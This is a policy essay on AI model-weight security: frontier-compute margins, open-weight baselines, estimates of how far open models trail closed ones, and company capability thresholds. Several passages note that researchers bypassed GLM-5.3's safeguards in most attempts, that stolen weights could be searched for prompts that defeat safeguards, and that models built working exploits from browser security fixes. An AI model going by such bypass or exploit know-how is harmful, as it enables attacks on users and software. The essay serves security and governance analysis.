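The largest run and the most capable model can belong to different companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

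The EU AI Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is arguably a proxy for one that moves with the frontier. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the Commission would have to keep updating the number. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission hadn't committed to an update.

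### How many models a margin covers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models different compute thresholds would cover. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A margin gives a much steadier count, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

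The count stays steady partly because of the method. If developers keep dividing compute between large and small models in roughly the same way, the number of models near the top barely changes, however large the largest run gets.

The low end of the forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP, 103 by the end of 2028, already looks too low. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models, two of them above 10^26 FLOP, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Reaching 103 would take about 1.7 new models a month, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers were already announcing roughly two a month in 2024. Reaching the high end, 306, would take 6.5 a month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

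The number of models near the frontier is less certain. The largest run on the mid-2025 list was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Six of the 33 models, including Grok 3, had estimates within a factor of ten of that figure, and eight had no numerical estimate. The true number was therefore probably between six and fourteen, counting models from as far back as 2023.

Epoch AI's own forecast is lower than Kumar and Manning's. Epoch found that since 2010, a median of three models a year were within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and it projected growth to 11 a year by 2030. It counts only notable models with a compute estimate, and counts models built on the same pretraining run as one. In its most aggressive scenario, more than 50 models are near the frontier in 2030. So a margin would probably keep a regulator's workload more manageable than a fixed threshold does, but the workload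 can't be relied on to stay at 15 models a year.

### Rank and danger

The main defect of a margin is that it depends on how a model's training compute compares with the largest run, while the harm a thief could do depends on the model's abilities. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP can help a novice make a pathogen. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold margin sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and the model needs strong security. A rival then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 10^26. The rule no longer requires strong security for the first model, although its weights haven't changed and would be just as useful to a terrorist.

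This happens quickly at recent growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, even a model that matches the largest run falls outside a tenfold margin after about 17 months. Better algorithms make the problem worse. If they also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model just below the cutoff next year will have fifteen times the effective compute of one just below it today.

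One very large run could also exempt almost everybody else. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 FLOP, above every publicly estimated run. A rule could instead cover the top ten models by compute, which is how Epoch AI defines frontier models in its database. One outlier would then displace only one other model. But the tenth model may be very dangerous in some years and harmless in others, and a company that trains several large models could push its competitors off the list.

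A trigger based on a margin over the frontier requires unnecessary security when all frontier models are harmless. Anthropic's 2023 policy gives a language model from 2018 as an example of a system that obviously poses no risk of catastrophe, but such a trigger would have required strong security for the largest model of 2018.

A developer can partly fix the defect by never relaxing a model's protection just because the frontier has moved. This keeps the first dangerous model protected, but it doesn't cover an equally dangerous model that another company starts training after the threshold has moved. A fixed minimum would help more. It would require strong security for any model that is either near the frontier or above a set level of ability, so the margin could only add protection.

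There is a decent argument that a model's danger depends partly on how well society can defend against it. Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at managing a given ability, and that AI may help defenders as well as attackers. A stolen hacking model is less useful if defenders have already used a better one to find and fix the same flaws. This could justify weaker protection for an old cyber model, at least once defenders have had time to act. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a better model doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen unless somebody has used it to develop vaccines, detectors or other defences.

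### The models most worth stealing

A defender of margins can reply that security should go first to the models that thieves most want. A state with its own AI programme gains little from stealing a model worse than its own, but could save a lot of time and money by stealing the best one in the world. Security specialists and the government agencies that could help with the highest levels of protection are scarce, so it makes sense for them to start with a handful of leading models. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about regulation: a threshold above the existing frontier concentrates attention on the few models most likely to be risky, but misses others.

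This reply is mostly right about theft by a rival or a leading state, because stolen weights lose much of their value to such a thief as competitors catch up.

The reply fails for a thief who needs only a certain level of capability. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has no reason to attack the best-protected company if the tenth-best model is good enough and has only SL2 security. Such a thief can even use the margin to choose a target, because the models just outside it are the most capable ones with weaker protection. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, the thief doesn't need to steal one at all. Rank is therefore a reasonable guide to which models should get protection against states first, but a poor reason to protect the others only against amateurs.

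### Measuring a hidden frontier

A developer knows its own planned compute, but to calculate a margin it also needs its rivals' figures, which are increasingly kept secret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders need these numbers to calculate training compute.

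Epoch AI estimates many of the undisclosed training compute figures from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then uses the curve to infer a model's undisclosed compute from its score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2, a very efficient model, at 4.6 times its true compute. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason.

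If the largest run is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, a tenfold margin could start anywhere from about 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP couldn't tell whether the rule applied. Many estimates are rougher. In Epoch AI's database, figures labelled speculative could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Estimating compute from scores also undermines the point of a compute rule, because the result is a measure of capability expressed in FLOP.

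Another approach is to estimate how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips, up from 386,000 a year earlier. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would produce about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the largest known run. This is an upper bound, because OpenAI also uses its chips to serve around a billion users and to run experiments. Nor can we tell from the number of chips how much compute went into any one model.

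The largest publicly known training run may be much smaller than the largest actual one. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run in September 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either growth slowed sharply, which is possible given the move towards post-training, or companies have done larger runs without revealing their size.

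Capability margins have a similar problem. Anyone can test a public model, but leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the best public score is only a lower limit on the frontier.

A developer that underestimates the frontier errs on the side of safety, because it thinks it is closer to the leaders than it is and protects its weights more than the rule requires. But a developer that wants to avoid the expense can pick the highest plausible estimate of its rivals' compute, and outsiders could not easily show that the estimate was wrong.

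The line also moves while the model is in training. In the earlier example, nearly seven months pass between approval of the run on 1 October 2026 and the end of pretraining. With fivefold yearly growth, a line that starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP reaches about 1.2 × 10^26 by then. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need strong security when the developer approves it, but not when it finishes. It would be sensible to use the line as it stands at approval. A regulator could also collect each company's largest run in confidence and publish a single threshold for the coming year. Developers could then plan around a known number and would have little room to choose estimates that suit them.

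### What companies promise about their competitors

Safeguards are the hardest reference point to observe, but company policies use them most, usually as a reason to do less than the policy would otherwise require.

In 2023 Anthropic rejected this reasoning. A footnote to its first policy allowed it to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but availability through other companies' language models didn't count. Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each company uses the others' risky models to excuse its own. The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would first have to consult governments and make its case in public.

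The 2026 policy lets Anthropic take competitors into account through marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

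The strength of the marginal argument for weight security depends on how many weak targets there are. If a thief tries to steal from five companies with equally dangerous models, with a 50% chance of success at each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 97%. If one company improves its security enough to cut the thief's chance there to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 94%. If all five do so, it falls to 41%. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own effort makes little difference, but if they all decide not to improve for that reason, the overall chance stays at 97%. A company whose model is clearly the best can't use this argument, because a thief can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

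Anthropic's policy also commits the company to tightening its rules in response to competitors. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
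| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has already announced that it meets that threshold, so these commitments may matter soon. But the first two will rarely apply, because they require evidence which competitors have good reason to hide. The gaps between leading US companies are also so small that it is hard to be sure no rival is close, and a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. The third is the most practical for weight security because it could apply to one measure at a time, such as a hardware limit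 on outgoing data.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky defends, in a personal capacity, the policy rewrite he led at Anthropic. He notes that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally disruptive. These arguments are weaker against measures that cause a few weeks' delay or some inconvenience, since a company can take those without losing its position at the frontier.

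OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception. If another developer creates or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser and sets no comparable conditions. It recommends its measures to the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

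OpenAI's version is the best of these in theory because it sets a minimum for its safeguards. But that minimum depends on the other developer's safeguards, so if that company's security is very poor, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be better. The comparison is also much easier for safeguards that users encounter, such as refusals and classifiers, than for weight security. An outsider can test whether a rival's chatbot helps with a weapon, but can't see who has access to the rival's servers or whether hardware limits the data leaving them.

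## The best open-weight model as a security baseline

The best open-weight model is an attractive reference point for a frontier-relative trigger because anyone can download and test it, and everyone knows its weights are unprotected. Outsiders can't inspect a rival's servers to learn how secure a closed model is. Under this kind of trigger, a closed model needs strong security only if it is more capable than every model already available to download.

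### What a theft adds

Stealing a model's weights does harm only to the extent that it lets the thief do something they couldn't otherwise do. If an equally capable model is free to download, the theft does very little harm. A developer should therefore reserve strong protection for models more capable than the best open-weight model.

This reasoning is sounder than the excuse that rivals' security is just as weak. In the earlier example of five badly protected companies, better security at one still slightly reduced the thief's overall chance of success. If one of the five models has open weights, that chance is 100% whatever the other four companies do.

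A thief wouldn't save on running costs by stealing a closed model either. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 100 million tokens to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. These figures are only a rough guide, because a thief would pay for chips instead of list prices.

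The argument covers only copying. Weight security also stops intruders from altering a model that many customers rely on, and an open model of equal ability does not reduce that danger. Someone who holds a product's exact weights can also search them for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then use those prompts against the public service. A developer that accepts the argument should still protect its weights against tampering.

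### Two clauses that use the baseline

The EU's Code of Practice exempts a model from its entire security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one ..." whose parameters are "publicly available for download". For any other model, the commitment applies "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

The clause doesn't specify which capabilities count or how much worse the model has to be. On a strict reading, the model must be worse at everything, so one that is slightly better than the open models at a harmless skill, such as Finnish grammar, would keep its full protection. On a loose reading, a lower average score is enough. A sensible reading would compare the capabilities that make a model dangerous, but the clause isn't limited to those.

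The loose reading would already exempt some very capable models. The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it an average score of 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Anthropic, which signed the Code, could have argued once the Kimi weights were out that the Code no longer required it to protect Fable 5.1, but nothing suggests that it did.

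The American AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department dropped before companies had to comply, applied a similar idea to export licences by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one. If "powerful" refers to compute, this exemption had almost no effect in January 2025, because the licence requirement started at 10^26 operations and Meta's largest Llama model had used only 3.8 × 10^25.

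The framework also covered models that a company builds by training an open one further. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's analysis, it controlled such a model only if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train "the most advanced open-weight model", whichever was higher. The 25% figure would have been the higher one only once an open model had passed 10^26 operations. If the most advanced open model had used 2 × 10^26, a company could have added up to 5 × 10^25 operations of its own and exported the result without a licence.

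Reasoning training has disproved that rule's assumption that modest extra training adds only modest ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. If a company can improve an open model that much in private, the result may be well above the open frontier and worth stealing.

### How far open models trail

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because closed models had improved and no better open model had appeared. The lag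 grows until a better open model is released, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value in each cycle.

Other groups use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and averages the gap over several months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that measures hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of spatial reasoning that uses photos of partly built IKEA furniture.

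The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines tests from several fields, some of them private, to estimate a model's ability. It uses the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index without the term for how sharply scores rise with ability. Each additional 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same approach.

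| Source | What it compares | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
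| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Trend across open models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Best open models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | Nearly 6 months |

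Most of these figures lie between three and eight months. The choice of tests explains a good part of the spread. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

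The general indices are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data from May, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval is wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models, though all the models probably share some of the error.

It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap is up from three months in October 2025, but AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but two fitted trends are weak evidence for that forecast, and Mozilla has long championed open source.

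The gap varies a lot by skill, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 93% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42% | 80% |
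| Building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21% | 57% |

The scores in mathematics and science are nearly tied partly because the tests are easy, and two models that both score close to 100% may still differ on harder questions. The bottom two tests can show a gap more easily, and they measure skills closer to those an attacker needs.

Hardly any public tests measure the gap for biological weapons. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether the answers are accurate, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. A company that wants to use the baseline for biology has to run its own tests on both models.

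### What six months are worth

Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months, and the developer in the earlier example releases its model on 2 August 2027. An open model of equal ability should then appear around 2 February 2028. If a thief copies the weights on release day and needs a month to set up chips and train away the refusals, the theft gives a five-month head start. The table shows how the head start changes with the date of the theft. It allows two months of preparation for the unfinished model because the thief has to do the post-training as well.

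| Date of theft | Weights usable from | Head start over an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2027, end of pretraining | 26 June 2027 | Just over 7 months |
| 2 August 2027, release | 2 September 2027 | 5 months |
| 2 November 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 months |
| 2 January 2028 | 2 February 2028 | None |

Stolen weights could put a thief somewhat more than six months ahead of the best open-weight model, because published lags start from a closed model's release and the weights exist for months before that. They are most valuable to steal early in that period, when the developer has had the least chance to test them.

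The baseline is less useful when security upgrades are slow. In the earlier example, a developer that waited for test results on 21 June 2027 and then needed a year to upgrade would have SL4 ready in June 2028, more than four months after an equally capable open model had appeared. The upgrade would protect only the next model. A company at the frontier always has some model above the baseline, so it still needs to build strong protection, though it can stop applying that protection to older models. Developers whose best model is already behind the open frontier benefit much more.

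A few months can still matter a great deal in hacking. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones. Anthropic used the lag this way when it gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic article (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone who stole the weights in April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

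An attacker may need less than a month. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An intruder who gets into a network this way can stay there long after an equally good open model is released.

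A thief's head start over open-weight models matters less when defences take years to build. If a stolen model helps someone make a pathogen in August, and an open model would give the same help the following February, few vaccines or detectors will be ready by either date. Bringing the danger forward by half a year is still harmful, but the world would have faced it anyway, unless governments would have used the half-year's warning to prepare or to stop the open release.

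For a state with a large supply of chips, the lead could last much longer than the lag. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists the theft of a model capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it can do the research needed to build a better model. The thief would spend the five-month lag developing a successor, so an open equivalent of the stolen model would arrive too late to close the gap. The calculation above also covers only a single theft. A thief with lasting access to the company's systems could take each new model as it appears and keep a permanent lead over everyone who relies on open models.

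### Equal scores and unequal dangers

A closed model can have the same average score as an open one and still be much better at something dangerous. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was only 95 days behind by Raschka's general measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 that same month on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

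Developers can also create such differences deliberately. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This was a responsible decision, but it makes K3.1 Pro a poor baseline for a closed model whose developer didn't cut that data. The two models could have equal average scores even if only the closed one would be useful to a hacker. Someone could try to train the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro, but that takes data and expertise that a thief with the closed model wouldn't need.

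Safeguards can distort the comparison in the other direction. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as a deployed system "with fallbacks", which presumably means another model answers when a safeguard blocks a request. A thief would have the weights without the fallbacks, so the public score may understate how capable the stolen model would be.

The obvious remedy is to compare the models one dangerous skill at a time, with safeguards off. A developer would relax its protection only if an open model matched its own model in hacking, biology and any other field it worries about. Underestimating the open model would make the developer protect its own weights for longer than necessary, while underestimating its own model may lead it to drop protection that it needs. It should therefore put the most effort into eliciting its own model's abilities.

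Even a skill-by-skill comparison can go out of date with one release. About a month after Kimi K3's weights came out, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues compare this ability to that of Mythos Preview, announced five months before their article. Barry's lag is longer, at 6–7 months, probably because his index covers more hacking skills. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has some interest in stressing this weakness. However, the safeguards hardly affect the baseline, because anyone who hosts an open model can remove them.

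Scores may also exaggerate how useful an open model is. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, according to Raschka. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which people pay to use closed models. The baseline argument was therefore weaker in early 2025 than the benchmarks suggested, and has become stronger since.

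Companies may have unreleased models that are far ahead of their public ones, as Raschka notes about his own figures. Published lags would then understate how far open models trail, but the rule would still work, because a developer can compare its own unreleased model directly with the best open one without knowing what its rivals have. An unreleased model far above that baseline needs strong protection.

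### Whether the baseline will keep rising

The six-month calculation assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of strong models. Some companies have become more cautious. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus are available only through an API, although both companies published the weights of many earlier models. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that delays a model because of its hacking ability might decide not to release the weights of a later one.

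Open releases seem fairly likely to continue for now. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, so the supply doesn't depend on a single company. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

If open releases stopped, the baseline would stay where it was, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. A closed model weaker than an existing open one would still need no special protection against copying. But a closed model stronger than any open one might stay valuable to a thief for years instead of months. A developer can therefore safely rely on open models that already exist, but it shouldn't give a new model weaker security because it expects an open equivalent later.

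The forecast is even less certain if open models keep up partly by copying closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. They might fit because a copier learns only from the answers it can get, and closed developers try to block answers about exploits. The results would also fit if Moonshot had put less effort into its model's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence either way. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to its own reinforcement learning, a claim that is also hard to check from outside.

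A thief can download a distilled open model as easily as one developed independently, but the source of a model's abilities matters a lot for forecasting how far open models will lag behind closed ones. If closed developers got better at blocking distillation, the lag could grow, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. The lag may already be longer than the averages suggest for dangerous skills that developers keep out of their public answers.

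Copying also creates a perverse incentive under this baseline. A developer that fails to stop rivals from distilling its model helps to raise the open frontier, which reduces its own duty to protect its weights under a rule like the EU's exemption. Publishing one of its own models could have the same effect. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count what other companies' language models make available. That approach would avoid this problem, but it is too strict for judging a single theft, since the thief can download the open model.

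## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, that requires stronger protection once a model has it. Unlike a frontier margin or an open-weight baseline, it doesn't move when other companies release better models. Most leading AI companies now build their safety policies around such thresholds, but they require very different levels of weight security for similar abilities.

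### From a feared harm to a security level

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a harm, such as a terrorist group releasing a pathogen, and asks what currently stops the group. If the obstacle is a lack of expertise, the dangerous capability is being able to guide someone with basic training through work that normally takes a specialist. The company tests for that capability, decides which results show that a model has it, and chooses how well to protect such a model.

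OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. To test for biological weapons risk, OpenAI divides the making of a weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the release, and has experts write questions about them, including how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. Slower work, such as laboratory studies by outsiders, can follow. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership makes the decision, so a high score alone doesn't establish that the model has crossed the threshold.

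OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that meet several conditions, one of which is that the company can measure them. It has none for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can study their development fully without access to classified information. A dangerous ability can therefore lack a threshold simply because the company has no good test for it.

The security level a company chooses depends on who would gain from stealing the model. A state that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners, so a company might reasonably protect such a model only against criminals and terrorists. A model that can design new pathogens or do AI research would help such a state too.

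This reasoning can fail when the thief isn't the person who uses the model. A state might steal the weights for commercial reasons and then lose control of them, or a criminal group might sell them to somebody more dangerous. The weights also contain all the model's abilities, so a state with no interest in beginners' biology may still want them for hacking. The company therefore has to apply the highest security level that any of the model's abilities requires.

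### Who the ASL-3 Security Standard should stop

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the ASL-3 Security Standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with common techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and states that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider. Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't help these attackers do much more harm.

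Anthropic distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has permanent access to those systems, or is allowed to request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to copy the weights.

Anthropic does have controls on insiders with access to the weights. In October 2024, it described plans to remove permanent high-level access and to grant temporary access only to employees who gave a reason, used a hardware key and got a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim these controls would stop a determined insider with access.

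The rest of the standard mostly requires Anthropic to show that it has identified the likely attacks, follows recognised security frameworks, and has planned for audits that include testing by outside experts. Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

### Anthropic's change from requirements to recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy set a required level of security for each capability threshold. Version 3.4, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

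| Ability | Security under version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommendation to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of biological or chemical weapon | ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helping expert teams to develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
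| Doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 | No such threshold | None |
| Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on extreme security, and central logs of AI development | Roughly SL4 |

ASL-4 security was meant to stop states from stealing model weights, but Anthropic hadn't yet specified the controls it would require when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic now uses ASLs only for existing protections, because it found listing controls for future models too rigid. Instead, it asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

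The definition of the second ability also changed. In version 2.2, the model could turn a team of newly qualified biologists into something close to a world-class state weapons programme. In version 3.4, it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit. The resulting weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

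For a model with that ability, Anthropic's recommendation is fairly strict, but its own plan is much weaker. The plan extends ASL-3 protections to more kinds of dangerous use, which affects the classifiers that screen requests but does not in itself make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" its present security, so it may well do more, but it commits to no more security for a model that could help start a new pandemic than for one that helps a beginner with a known pathogen.

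The recommendation in the first row is oddly weak. The old ASL-2 standard was meant to stop "opportunistic" attackers, and organised criminals are more capable than those. However, a developer must also argue convincingly that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer who took that requirement seriously would probably adopt something like ASL-3 anyway.

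SL4 also looks too low for automated research. Anthropic wants a strong argument that nobody, including groups backed by top states, will become significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights. RAND's SL4 stops leading states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. Few targets seem more likely to be a top priority than a model that can do AI research, so protecting one would call for SL5. Anthropic allows for this by tying the required level to the strongest plausible attackers, and its own research projects are about security against the best-resourced attackers.

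The same clause could lower the requirement. Developers and states that accept a credible system of industry-wide safety rules wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If all the leading states joined, defenders would mainly have to worry about smaller states and criminals. This makes sense in principle, but a state can sign an agreement and keep spying.

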